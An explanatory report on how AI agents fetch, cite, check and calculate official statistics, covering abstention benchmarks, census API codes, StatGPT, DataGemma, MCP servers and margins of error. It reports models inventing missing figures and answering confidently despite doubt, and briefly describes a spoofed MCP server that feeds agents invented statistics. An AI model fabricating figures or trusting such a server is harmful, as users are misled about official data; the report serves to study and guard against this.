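Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, the reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in math and science. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made their answers more accurate but generally made them worse at abstaining.

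This might be because reasoning training usually uses problems that have an answer, so it rarely teaches a model to recognize when there isn't one. But the comparison covers only two pairs of models, and the benchmark dates from the time of GPT-4o and o1, so it doesn't show how reasoning affects the leading models of late 2026.

AbstentionBench also defines abstention broadly enough that an answer with a caveat can count. For example, "12.9%, but this may be out of date" could pass as an abstention, though Jackson and colleagues would probably grade it as wrong.

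### How often do current models guess?

Jackson and colleagues work at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which runs their test on new models. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to the firm, and gives models no tools. Jackson and colleagues originally instructed models to answer only if confident, and told them that abstaining was better than being wrong.

The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. A rate of 59% means that when the model did not get a question fully right, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise declined or gave a partial answer. It doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers were wrong.

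That 59% is the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The model also had the second-highest share of right answers, so the rate applies to the relatively few questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's reasoning was set to high, so a model can use a high reasoning setting and still hold back from guessing.

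Other companies use "hallucination rate" to mean different things. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later that day changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 50%, so it and OpenAI were almost certainly not measuring the same thing.

These rates don't measure how often a model gets official statistics wrong, especially if it can look them up. They still matter for agents, because a model that doesn't detect gaps in its memory may not search when it should. Jackson and colleagues suggest that even a model with little knowledge can work well with tools if it detects those gaps. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the original questions right but had a guessing rate of 26%.

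### Can the prompt cause abstention?

A model may also abstain because of the prompt's wording. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 1,000 logic questions to answer "true" or "false". Every question had a definite answer, but when they added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. The same change had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

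When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions on which models had abstained, this time without the option to abstain. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The team concludes that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer.

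The decision rule complicates that conclusion. At 66% accuracy, answering is worthwhile if c is 1 but not if c is 3, and nobody had told the models the penalty for an error. The abstentions were also somewhat informative, because the models' accuracy on all the questions was higher, at 79.4%. When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always said the question was unanswerable, an explanation that looks clearly wrong.

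This result comes from small models solving logic puzzles, and a question about a poverty rate has no list of options. It is still a reason to be careful with any test that invites models to say "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2026) now varies the wording of that option across ten alternatives in a related multiple-choice test. Ling and colleagues found that the wording makes little difference, so comparing runs with and without the option would be more informative.

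### Who decides what an error costs?

People differ in how much a wrong figure would hurt them. Someone settling an argument with a friend may prefer a good guess to no answer, while someone writing a grant application may not. This affects which model is best, as the following table shows. Artificial Analysis published the scores for c = 1. The other figures are calculations from its published results, and rounding makes the last column uncertain by several points.

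| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 3 | Score if c = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Opus 5.5 knows the most of the three and beats Argon when errors are cheap. When errors are expensive, Argon comes first, because it rarely guesses. (A model that knew about a higher penalty might guess less, so the last two columns may be too harsh.)

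An agent usually can't tell which kind of user it has. It can give its confidence and let users decide, or ask what the figure is for when a lot seems to depend on it. Looking up the figure makes the problem much smaller. In the worked example, answering from memory at 60% is worthwhile only for users whom an error hurts less than 1.5 times as much as a right answer helps. With the query, that limit rises to 17 times, so the same answer suits almost everyone.

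## How does an agent fetch a published figure and show where it came from?

To fetch a published figure, an agent turns an everyday question into a query made of codes, sends it to an agency's database, and copies the right number from the reply. The database lookup is very reliable. Most mistakes happen when the agent chooses what to ask for, or when it reads the reply and puts the number into a sentence.

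### From question to query

An agent asked "What's the poverty rate in Flagstaff?" has to match "poverty rate" to something an agency measures, which for a town is the official rate. People's words often don't quite fit an agency's categories. In *From Natural Language to Structured Solr Queries using LLMs* (2024), a presentation about a prototype search tool, a search for "sulfur dioxide emissions" uses the database category "Sulphur Oxides". That category is slightly broader, so a published figure from it would not be exactly what the person asked for.

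The agent then chooses a dataset and a vintage. In the Census Bureau's API, the five-year American Community Survey (ACS) estimates for 2020–2024 and the one-year estimates for 2024 both have the vintage "2024". An agent that relies on the vintage alone could present a five-year figure as if it described a single year.

*Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, describes a similar problem. The team tested AI systems for the US Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for technologists. One dataset was PLACES, a set of local health estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The 2024 release of PLACES contains data from 2022. When asked for 2022 figures, chatbots typically tried the 2022 release, which has older data.

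Software can also hide vintages from an agent. cyanheads' *imf-mcp-server*, an unofficial tool for IMF data, leaves old vintages out of its list of datasets unless the agent asks for them. This suits most questions, but an agent that doesn't know about the setting could conclude that the IMF's October 2025 forecasts are no longer available.

Places have codes too. Arizona is 04, the city of Flagstaff is 23620 and Coconino County is 005. The usual mistake is to pick a different place with the same name. Mendoza and colleagues ask about both West Lafayette, Indiana, where 13.8% of adults received food stamps in 2022, and West Lafayette, Ohio, where 21.3% did.

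Next, the agent chooses the variable. The ACS poverty table, S1701, has separate columns for the number of people whose poverty status the Census Bureau determined, the number who were poor, and the percentage who were poor. An agent that reads a count instead of the percentage will probably notice, because a number like 11,800 is too large to be a percentage. Mixing up two percentages is harder to notice. PLACES gives both a crude rate and an age-adjusted rate, which is what the rate would be if the town had a standard mix of ages. For lack of social support in West Lafayette, Indiana, the crude rate is 26.5% and the age-adjusted rate is 22.3%.

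The core of the finished query looks like this:

`get=NAME,S1701_C03_001E,S1701_C03_001M&for=place:23620&in=state:04`

The agent requests the place's name, the estimated percentage (a variable whose name ends in E) and the margin of error (a variable whose name ends in M). If the agent leaves out the margin of error, the API returns the estimate alone, with no sign that anything is missing.

A query can also fail, for example because the database is down or the agent used a code that doesn't exist. The agent should then tell the user that it couldn't reach the data. If it gives a figure from memory without mentioning the failure, the user will think the figure came from the agency.

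Finally, the agent quotes the 18.2% with its source, "Census Bureau, 2020–2024 American Community Survey, table S1701." The table number matters because a general link is weak evidence for a specific figure. Mendoza and colleagues warn that a user could see a link to the PLACES website and trust a figure that the chatbot had looked up incorrectly or falsely attributed to PLACES. A good reference leads to the figure itself or gives enough detail for someone to repeat the query.

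### Codes that look like numbers

When the ACS has no usable figure, the API returns a large negative number in its place. The Census Bureau's notes on the API explain what each one means:

| Code | Where it appears | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −666666666 | Estimate | The Bureau could not compute the estimate, usually because the sample had too few responses. |
| −999999999 | Estimate or margin of error | The area had too few sample cases for the Bureau to display the figure. |
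| −888888888 | Estimate or margin of error | The figure does not apply or is not available. |
| −222222222 | Margin of error | The sample had too few responses to compute a margin. |
| −333333333 | Margin of error | The median falls in an open-ended top or bottom group, so there is no margin. |
| −555555555 | Margin of error | The Bureau set the estimate to match its official population estimates, so a sampling margin is not appropriate. |

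A careless agent can report these codes as values. If it tells someone that the median income in their neighborhood is −$666,666,666, they will know something went wrong. But if they ask which neighborhood in the county has the lowest median income, the agent may sort the list, find the code at the bottom, and name a neighborhood that has no estimate. The person can't see this error if the agent leaves out the figure and gives only the name.

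The code −555555555 appears in place of a margin of error beside the ACS population total for the whole country. It means that the total has no sampling error, because the Bureau took it from another source. An agent might misread the code as meaning that the margin is unknown or very large.

Some codes even look like real values. A median household income of 250,001 in the API means "$250,000 or more", so an agent that quotes "$250,001" reports a precise income that the Census Bureau never estimated.

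The safest solution is to have ordinary software replace each code with its meaning before the language model receives the reply.

### StatGPT

StatGPT, the IMF's tool, gets from a question to a figure in six steps, according to *CLAUDE.md*, a guide to its code for AI programming tools. The system:

1. cleans up the question
2. picks out countries and dates
3. searches for matching indicators
4. chooses a dataset
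5. checks that the dataset has the figures
6. runs the query

The system searches for indicators using keywords, similarity of meaning and a language model's judgment. In step 5, it checks whether the figure is missing before trying to answer.

According to the *GTDC Portal User Guide*, StatGPT also displays the source, the data and the processing steps on the website. Users can open and change the filters for country, indicator and period. Tebrake calls this "a query that you control" and concludes that there are no hallucinations. That control helps an economist who recognizes a wrong indicator in the filter. It helps much less when users don't know what the indicators mean, and those users have the most to gain from asking in everyday words.

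More than 100 representatives of statistical organizations evaluated StatGPT 2.0 on eight public datasets, according to BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility*. The number of testers doesn't show how often the answers were right.

For people who use an ordinary chatbot instead, Tebrake and colleagues suggest imitating this process with a series of prompts. The user starts with a broad question, narrows it down to one dataset, and only then asks for the figure.

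### DataGemma

Google tried two other designs in 2024 with DataGemma, a set of small language models connected to Data Commons, its large public collection of statistics. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both designs on 101 questions, five of them unrelated to statistics.

In Retrieval Interleaved Generation, the model answers from memory but writes a short question next to each statistic, such as "What is the unemployment rate in California?" Other software turns the question into a query to the Data Commons database. The user then sees the model's number and the Data Commons number side by side. The model learned to do this from about 400 examples.

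In the other design, the system retrieves data before writing an answer. A small model breaks the user's question into simpler ones, Data Commons returns tables, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes an answer from those tables. The prompts averaged 38,000 tokens (words or parts of words) because comparing all US states or all countries can require many tables.

The results look very different:

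| | Figures beside the model's own | Retrieval before answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the team checked | Whether the Data Commons figure was correct | Whether the figure in the answer matched the retrieved table |
| Correct, smaller model | 57.7% of 366 figures | 98.6% of 210 figures |
| Correct, larger model | 58.8% of 114 figures | 98.9% of 190 figures |

The second design's 99% measures how accurately Gemini copied numbers from the tables it received, not how often its answers were right. A number copied correctly from a table for the wrong year or measure would still count as accurate. The team assessed the tables' relevance separately. The second design also answered only 24 to 29 of the 101 questions with statistics from Data Commons. In many of the other cases, the collection didn't have the data or the small model wrote the wrong query.

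The 58% is closer to what a user cares about. Wrong figures came mainly from Data Commons returning something related to the question instead of the exact figure, which it often didn't have. Even so, the figures from Data Commons were right far more often than the models' own numbers, which were right 5% to 17% of the time.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also asked people who didn't know the project to compare answers. They preferred the side-by-side design's answers to the ordinary model's 62% of the time with the smaller model and 76% with the larger one. The team suspects that people simply like answers with statistics in them. If so, user ratings are a poor test of whether the statistics are correct.

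These models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Google is still working on access to official data. In September 2026 the UN replaced its statistics portal, UNdata, with one it developed with Google for both people and AI agents, according to 24matins' *Les statistiques de l'ONU se mettent à l'heure de l'IA* (2026).

### MCP servers

StatGPT and DataGemma are complete systems. An MCP server is a smaller piece that lets an existing AI system use a database. It follows the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and most large AI companies have since adopted.

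The server gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each. Suppose a user asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The model selects a tool for PLACES data, which requires a year, a measure and a type of area. It fills in "2018", "DENTIST" and "county", along with the county's name. The server turns these into a proper API query, so the model doesn't need details of how the agency's API works. The server then returns the result, and the model writes the answer.

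The Census Bureau has published an MCP server for its data, with separate tools for listing datasets, finding a place's codes and fetching figures. These tools handle much of the work in the Flagstaff example, but the model still has to decide which dataset fits the question. StatGPT does more of that work itself, with its own search for indicators. The two approaches can also be combined, because EPAM's *StatGPT Backend* (2025), the tool's public code, includes an MCP server that lets other AI systems use StatGPT's tools.

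Anyone can set up an MCP server, and Mendoza and colleagues found several unofficial ones for census data. Some may be excellent, but their builders may not know the data as well as the agency does. An attacker could also give a tool nearly the same name as an official one, so that an agent sends its queries to the wrong server. That server could return invented statistics, like the fake website in the experiment. Mendoza and colleagues propose a government registry of tested servers, so that AI systems can find the official ones.

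### The Digital Corps pilot

Mendoza and colleagues ran their tests in July and August 2025. Besides PLACES, they used USAspending, a much more complicated database of federal contracts, grants and loans.

They first tested the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash), asking each question ten times. When asked for a specific figure from PLACES, ChatGPT was wrong in 73% of trials and Gemini declined to answer in 63%. On USAspending, neither gave a single correct figure. Yet both were good at explaining how the data were made. On PLACES methodology, ChatGPT was right 93% of the time and Gemini 88%. An agent can therefore explain a dataset well even when it can't retrieve figures from it.

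Part of the reason is that many government websites load their figures with JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the reader's browser. The chatbots' web tools apparently didn't run it, so they received the pages without the numbers.

The team then tried seven ways of asking ChatGPT the same questions. Naming the dataset didn't help. When the team asked ChatGPT to write the API query, only 17% of its queries were valid. But when they pasted the API's reply into the prompt, ChatGPT found the right number essentially every time.

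The team built an MCP server for each dataset and tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without them. Claude answered none of ten new PLACES questions without the server and all ten correctly with it. Of 19 USAspending questions that the server could handle, Claude answered 17 (89.5%) correctly and one partly correctly. It got the other one wrong when part of the USAspending API was down.

The report's headline is that accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. The 95% appears to be the average of 100% and a USAspending score of 89.5%, which leaves out three questions that the server had no tools for. If Claude got all three wrong, its USAspending score would be 17 out of 22, or 77%. Seven of the 19 USAspending questions counted were about definitions and methods, which the earlier models could already answer from the web. On PLACES, Claude gave no false figures without the server but explained how to find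 the data, so the improvement was from no answer to a right answer.

The results were more worrying on the three questions that the server couldn't handle. With the server connected, Claude sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer where it had previously given none. It declined to answer in only 3.4% of all trials with a server, while in early tests ChatGPT declined 22% of the data questions and Gemini declined 80%. That comparison is weak because the models and questions were different. A plausible explanation for Claude's wrong answers is that a model with a tool for spending data treats every spending question as one the tool can answer. Mendoza and colleagues suggest instructing models to decline questions outside a tool's scope, but they haven't tested whether this works.

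The pilot is good evidence that a direct connection to the data helps a lot, at least for two datasets and the models of mid-2025. Newer models may be better at using websites and writing their own queries, so the advantage could now be smaller. A direct connection would probably still be faster. In one test, an AI system that operated the USAspending website as a person would took more than 16 minutes and gave a wrong answer, while the MCP server returned the correct answer in about a minute.

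### Is the figure right "every time"?

Tebrake and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT got most growth rates wrong, say that StatGPT gives users "the exact published figures, every time". This is true in the narrow sense that a successful query for a particular series, country and year always returns the number the database holds.

But the query can still be for the wrong series. An example in the user guide for StatGPT's website shows how this could happen. A user requests data on Japan's government debt for 2023, and StatGPT offers two datasets. One has government debt as a share of GDP. The other has "detailed portfolio investment in government debt securities", and when the user picks it, StatGPT prompts the user to choose the countries where Japan holds these investments. So the second dataset covers other governments' debt owned by investors in Japan, and even an exact figure from it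 would not answer the user's question.

StatGPT handles this fairly well. It asks instead of guessing, and it recommends the first dataset to users who are unsure. But it also describes both datasets as relevant to Japan's government debt, and a user drawn to the word "detailed" could easily choose the wrong one.

People make this kind of mistake too. One of the Digital Corps team's early questions was which Florida county has the most adults with depression. The team's own answer key gives Bradford County, with 5,110, and Putnam County, with 14,934 on the age-adjusted measure. This can't be right. The same key puts the number of adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County at 193,043, so a county that large almost certainly has far more than 15,000 adults with depression. The team seems to have looked up the counties with the highest *rate* of depression and then reported the number of people.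 The figures themselves may be perfectly accurate. (The question was not part of the later test with the MCP server.)

The Open Census MCP project, which works on AI access to census data, argues that the hard part is knowing which data fit the question, not getting the data. The evidence above mostly supports this. Once a model is connected to a database, its remaining errors are often about meaning. Without a connection, getting the data is still hard, as ChatGPT's 17% shows.

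Small risks also add up. If an agent has to choose a concept, dataset, vintage, place and variable, and gets each right 98% of the time, it will get all five right only about 90% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Copying the final number exactly doesn't correct a wrong choice made earlier.

"Every time" also depends on the agent using the database. StatGPT has other tools, including web search and publication search. An answer from these could contain a figure that no database query returned, so users need to see which tool supplied each number.

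### Sending the caveats with the number

An agent is more likely to choose the right series if the database describes each one. Hoppe and colleagues, in their paper for the US agencies' committee on methodology, propose that agencies send this information with every reply. An API would return each number with a description of the variable, its units and the date of the last update. It could also handle simple requests such as "describe this dataset" or "give me the latest value".

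They call this a move from "machine-readable" to "machine-understandable" data. The ACS API's value of −666666666 is machine-readable because any program can process it. It would be machine-understandable if the API also returned a note that the Census Bureau had too few responses to compute an estimate.

For Flagstaff, a fuller reply could include:

- the period, 2020–2024
- the boundary, the city and not the county
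- the margin of error and its 90% confidence level
- the people left out, such as students in dormitories
- the release date, and whether a correction has appeared since

The agent wouldn't need to search for these five caveats or remember them. It would still have to decide which to pass on, because a user who wants one number doesn't need all of them.

Each PLACES release uses data from two years earlier, but neither the CDC's methodology page nor its FAQ mentions the gap, according to Mendoza and colleagues. They found it in technical documentation on a company's website, which mentions it only for the 2023 release. A short note in each API reply ("data year: 2022") might have prevented many of the chatbots' errors.

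Hoppe and colleagues recommend that an agency test this by asking several chatbots a set of questions, improving the descriptions of one or two important datasets, and asking again. Their May 2025 paper is a proposal and has no results of its own. The Digital Corps pilot followed their suggestion to try MCP servers, but it didn't separate the effect of better descriptions from the effect of connecting to a server at all.

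Open-data licenses let other organizations copy and change official figures without publishing the descriptions that came with them, as the World Bank points out in a paper on AI-ready data. An agent that gets a figure from such a copy may never see the caveats. Data Stewards therefore recommend that AI systems name the producer of the data and, where possible, get the data from the original source.

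### Checking the number before the user sees it

A language model can also change a number after fetching the right one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a paper by Solatorio (2025) of the World Bank, proposes a way to catch such changes. Its example is the Philippines' economic growth in 2024.

The database returns the figure, 5.69201612823412%, with an ID, "0328", and a record of the country, year and indicator. The model has to attach this ID to the number when it writes its answer. Before the answer appears, a separate program looks up the ID and compares the number in the answer with the one the database returned. If they match, the user sees a mark showing that the number is verified. If they don't, the user sees a warning. A number without an ID gets no mark.

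The model can't award the mark itself. The program ignores any "verified" or check mark the model writes in its text, so the model can't make an invented figure look verified.

Some subjects need a stricter comparison than others. A drug dose may have to match exactly. For economic growth, an agency could allow rounding to one decimal place, or a small difference if the answer includes a word like "about". In Solatorio's demonstration, the rule required an exact match and the model wrote "5.69%", so the user saw a warning next to the figure even though it was correctly rounded.

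The paper's rounding rule is flawed because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the published poverty rate is 18.2% and the rule allows rounding to whole numbers, the program would mark a model's answer of "17.6%" as verified, since both numbers round to 18. It would be better to round only the published figure and require the model to write that rounded number.

Other errors would get past any comparison of numbers:

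- The model fetches the wrong series and copies it correctly.
- It writes that poverty was 16.8% in the city of Flagstaff and 18.2% in Coconino County. The figures are the wrong way round, but each matches its own ID.
- It reports −666666666 as a median income, which is exactly what the database returned.
- It describes the figure wrongly.

The last of these happens in the paper's demonstration, where the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", although nothing in the retrieved record called the figure a projection. The program warned about the harmless missing decimals but not about the word "projected", which could mislead someone.

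Solatorio acknowledges most of these limits. The method shows that a number matches its source, not that the source is right or that the reasoning makes sense. It works only if the model attaches the IDs, and it doesn't yet cover figures that an agent calculates itself. Solatorio reports promising early experiments but gives no success rate, and leaves the study of how people respond to the marks for future research.

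A user could easily take "verified" to mean that the whole sentence is correct. A label that claims less would help, such as "matches World Bank data: Philippines, GDP growth, 2024". The program could copy these words directly from the database record so that the model can't change them. A careful reader could see if the label gave the wrong country or year, but would still have to know whether GDP growth was the right statistic to look up.

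## When should an agent calculate a figure itself?

An agent should calculate a figure only when no agency has published one that answers the question. It should then run the calculation as code, tell the user that it calculated the result itself, and show the numbers it started from. For example, someone who asks how many poor people live in two neighboring towns will usually need a calculated figure, because agencies publish totals for single towns but not for every pair.

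### Why the published figure comes first

Before an agent adds up rows in a table, it should check for a shorter version that already combines them, because an agency calculates from all the answers it collected, while an agent usually has only the totals. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* (2019) gives an example from Loudoun County, Virginia. A detailed table lists 1,756 households with incomes of $25,000 to $29,999 and 1,781 with incomes of $30,000 to $34,999. Adding them gives 3,537 households, with a margin of error of 931 by the standard formula. A shorter table that already combines the two groups gives the same total and a more accurate margin of 973.

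A derived figure also needs several inputs, and the agent can choose the wrong dataset, place or variable for any of them.

If the agent has to calculate a figure, it should use code. A language model that does a sum in its text is predicting likely digits. Online Journalism Blog's *I tested AI tools on data analysis* (2025) explains that chatbots can now predict the code a person would write for the problem, and then run it. The leading models of late 2026 probably get a two-number sum right almost every time without code, but a real calculation may involve thousands of rows, and code leaves a record that someone else can check and rerun.

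### The margin of error of a derived figure

Every estimate in the American Community Survey (ACS) has a margin of error, so a figure derived from ACS estimates needs one too. Suppose that area A has 1,200 poor residents, with a margin of 210, and area B has 950, with a margin of 180. (Both areas are invented.) Together they have 2,150. To get the margin of the sum, the agent squares each margin, adds the squares and takes the square root:

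√(210² + 180²) = √76,500 ≈ 277

The agent could answer, "About 2,150 people in the two areas are poor, with a 90% margin of error of about 277. I added the published estimates for area A (1,200 ± 210) and area B (950 ± 180)." Adding the two margins directly would give 390, which is too wide because two separate samples are unlikely to both be far off in the same direction.

The same formula gives the margin of error for a difference. Area A is estimated to have 250 more poor residents than area B, again with a margin of 277, so the range runs from −27 to 527. Because this range includes zero, the data do not show at the 90% level that A has more poor residents. The two areas may still differ, and A's higher estimate is some evidence that it has more. If a user asks which area has more poor people, a fair answer is, "The estimate for area A is higher, but the difference is within the margin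 of error."

Checking whether the two ranges overlap, a common shortcut, can give the wrong result. If area A had 1,250 poor residents with the same margin, its range would be 1,040 to 1,460, which overlaps B's range of 770 to 1,130. But the difference would be 300, more than its margin of 277, so the data would still show that A has more poor residents.

An agent that makes many comparisons will also find some differences that aren't real. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Testing Tool*, a spreadsheet that does these tests, can compare up to 3,230 pairs of estimates at once. If none of those pairs really differed, about 323 would still appear to differ at the 90% confidence level.

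Proportions need a different formula. Call the part X, the whole Y and the proportion P, so that P = X/Y. The margin of P is

√(margin of X² − P² × margin of Y²) ÷ Y

Suppose the two areas have 11,000 residents in total, with a margin of 300. The poverty rate is then 2,150 ÷ 11,000, or 19.5%, and the formula gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. If the number under the square root is negative, the agent should replace the minus sign with a plus. It should also use a plus for a ratio in which X is not part of Y, such as the number of unmarried men per unmarried woman.

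All these formulas assume that the errors in the inputs are unrelated. This is reasonable for two separate areas, where the survey samples different addresses, but less so for two rows of one table, which come from the same sample. In that case, the calculated margin can be too narrow, as in Loudoun County, or too wide. The problem grows with the number of inputs, so the Census Bureau advises people to combine as few estimates as possible. Like the published margins, the calculated ones cover only sampling error.

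The special codes in the Census Bureau's API can ruin a margin of error calculation. When an estimate has no sampling error, the API gives −555555555 as its margin of error, and the Census Bureau tells users to enter zero instead. An agent that enters the code will square it, which removes the minus sign, and report a margin of more than 555 million people.

### Calculations that look valid but aren't

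Code can run without errors even when the calculation is invalid, as when an agent averages two medians to get a combined one. Suppose three households in one town have incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $31,000, and three in another have $32,000, $90,000 and $95,000. The medians are $30,000 and $90,000, which average to $60,000, but the median of all six households is $31,500. Weighting the two medians by population doesn't help, because a median depends on the whole list of incomes. If an agency publishes the number of households in each income group, the agent can add the counts for both towns, find the group that contains the middle household, and estimate the median from that.

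Averaging rates from areas with different populations is also wrong, but it is easier to fix. If 10% of 1,000 people are poor in one place and 30% of 9,000 in another, the combined rate is 28%, not 20%. The agent only has to add up the poor people in both places and divide by the total population.

Five-year estimates are harder to compare correctly. The 2019–2023 and 2020–2024 estimates share four years of data, so any change between them mostly reflects how 2024 differs from 2019. Suppose a town's poverty rate was 14% in 2019, 18% in each of the next three years, 19% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. If each five-year estimate were a simple average, the estimate would rise from 17.4% to 18.0%, even though poverty fell in the latest year. (A real five-year estimate isn't exactly an average, because the Census Bureau pools all the answers and weights them.) The Census Bureau's *Period Estimates in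 the American Community Survey* (2022) therefore recommends comparing only periods that don't overlap, such as 2015–2019 and 2020–2024.

According to the Census Bureau's *Comparing ACS Data*, users should never compare a one-year estimate with a five-year one. If an agent is comparing a city with a village too small to have one-year estimates, it should use the five-year estimate for both.

Mixing figures from before and after a revision can create or exaggerate a change. If an agent compares the US supplemental poverty rate for 2025 with the original 2024 rate rather than the corrected one, it will report a rise of 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.1.

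A city's boundaries can also change between estimates. A five-year estimate uses the boundaries of its final year, so the 2015–2019 figures describe the city's 2019 territory and the 2020–2024 figures describe its 2024 territory. If the city took in a poor suburb in 2022, its number of poor residents would rise even if nobody became poorer. The Bureau also converts incomes to the prices of the final year, so an agent has to adjust the older income figure for inflation before comparing the two.

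Even a comparison that follows all these rules may need a caveat. When the Census Bureau prepared its one-year estimates for 2024, it found unexpected differences from earlier years. It found no errors in collecting or processing the data, according to its *Guidance for Comparing the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates* (2025). Such differences may come partly from a change in the official population estimates that the Bureau uses to adjust the survey's results.

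Dividing by the wrong population produces an error that is hard to notice, as in the 15.4% poverty rate for Flagstaff that includes students in dormitories. The same error can occur with marriage figures. In 2015, 203,119 women in three Virginia areas next to Washington, DC, had never married. The survey table covers only women and girls aged 15 and over, so an agent should divide by the 630,498 people in that group, which gives 32.2%. Dividing by the whole female population would include younger girls and make the rate too low.

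Privacy protections complicate other sums and differences. Adding up the counts for many small census blocks also adds up the random noise in them, and subtraction can sometimes reveal a figure that an agency withheld.

### When an agent needs the individual records

Sometimes no combination of published tables can answer a question. A user might ask what share of Arizona's nurses in their thirties live with a parent, and no standard table combines these details. The agent then needs microdata, the records of individual people and households without their names and addresses. The Census Bureau publishes a sample of ACS records, the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS), which for 2020–2024 covers 5% of the country's housing units.

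Each record has a weight, which is roughly the number of people it represents. To count people, the agent adds up their weights instead of counting records. A training example by two Census Bureau staff, Fuller and Gamble (2020), in *Calculating Margins of Error the ACS Way*, shows how much this matters. Their example has eight records from Alaska:

| Age | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 5 |
| 15 | 34 |
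| 9 | 34 |
| 60 | 25 |
| 91 | 79 |
| 66 | 71 |
| 45 | 84 |
| 43 | 135 |

Six of the eight people are adults, so an agent that ignores the weights would say that 75% are adults. The adults' weights add up to 399 out of 467, so the correct estimate is 85.4%.

To get the margin of error, the agent uses replicate weights. These are 80 alternative sets of weights that together show how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. The agent:

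1. calculates the percentage again with each of the 80 sets
2. subtracts the original estimate from each result and squares the difference
3. adds up the squares and multiplies the total by 4/80
4. takes the square root, which gives the standard error
5. multiplies the standard error by 1.645, which gives the 90% margin

In this example, the first set of weights gives 89.3%, the second gives 74.0% and the last gives 91.3%. The squared differences add up to about 5,019, so the standard error is 15.8 percentage points and the margin of error is 26.1. The upper end would be 111.5%, which is impossible, so the agent should report it as 100%. The resulting range, 59% to 100%, is about as wide as one would expect with data from only eight people.

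The same five steps work for counts, averages and ratios, and they account for correlations between errors, which the simpler formulas ignore. The Census Bureau's Variance Replicate Tables also provide 80 alternative estimates of each figure in about 100 of its five-year tables. An agent adding up many rows of one of these tables can use these estimates to calculate a proper margin of error without using the microdata.

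Some replicate weights are negative, and an agent that deletes them to clean the data will get the wrong margin of error. The replicate-weight method can also give a median a margin of zero, often because many people rounded their answers to the same value. The Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) Accuracy of the Data (2020-2024)* explains that a median's standard error should never be zero, so the agent should treat this result as a failure of the method.

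Microdata are also a poor substitute for a published figure. They contain only part of the full sample, and the Bureau alters some records to protect privacy, so the results usually differ slightly from the official tables. The smallest areas that PUMS identifies have at least 100,000 people, so an agent can't use it to calculate a separate figure for a city the size of Flagstaff. The Bureau publishes a set of correct PUMS results for users to check their work against, and an agent should reproduce one of these before it relies on its own code.

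More detailed microdata often come with legal restrictions. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) points out that many access agreements let researchers keep individual records on their own computers but not send them to outside cloud services, where most leading language models run. A researcher with such data may have to use a model that runs locally.

### How well do agents analyze survey data?

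*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), a study from the policy research firm Mathematica, tested models on 35 questions with known answers, using microdata from the American Community Survey (ACS). Some questions required population estimates, and others required causal analysis, which tries to measure the effect of one thing on another. The models answered under one condition where they could only reason in text, and another where they could write and run Python code on the data.

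Models were much more accurate when they ran code. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) report in a post that errors without code were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusions. With code, models got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive questions right. ChatGPT 5.1 got all the causal questions right but not all the population estimates, which are closer to what a user of official statistics would ask for.

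The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, though. The models without code also had no access to the data, so they could only recall or guess the answers. Dotter and Shao treat that condition mainly as a check on whether the models had already seen the answers in training. The test shows that an agent needs data and code together, but not how much worse a model would do if it had the data and calculated in its text instead of with code.

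The gap between models may also be less impressive than it looks. If each model answered each descriptive question once, scores of 75% and 92% are possible only with 12 or 24 questions, so the best and worst models would be two or four questions apart.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongDA*, ran a larger test with 505 questions from 30 official publications about 17 US surveys, on subjects such as obesity, time use and doctoral careers. They gave the agents the raw data and the documentation but not the publications. The documentation averaged 263,000 tokens, and the agents had to find the right variables, weights and population in it before calculating anything.

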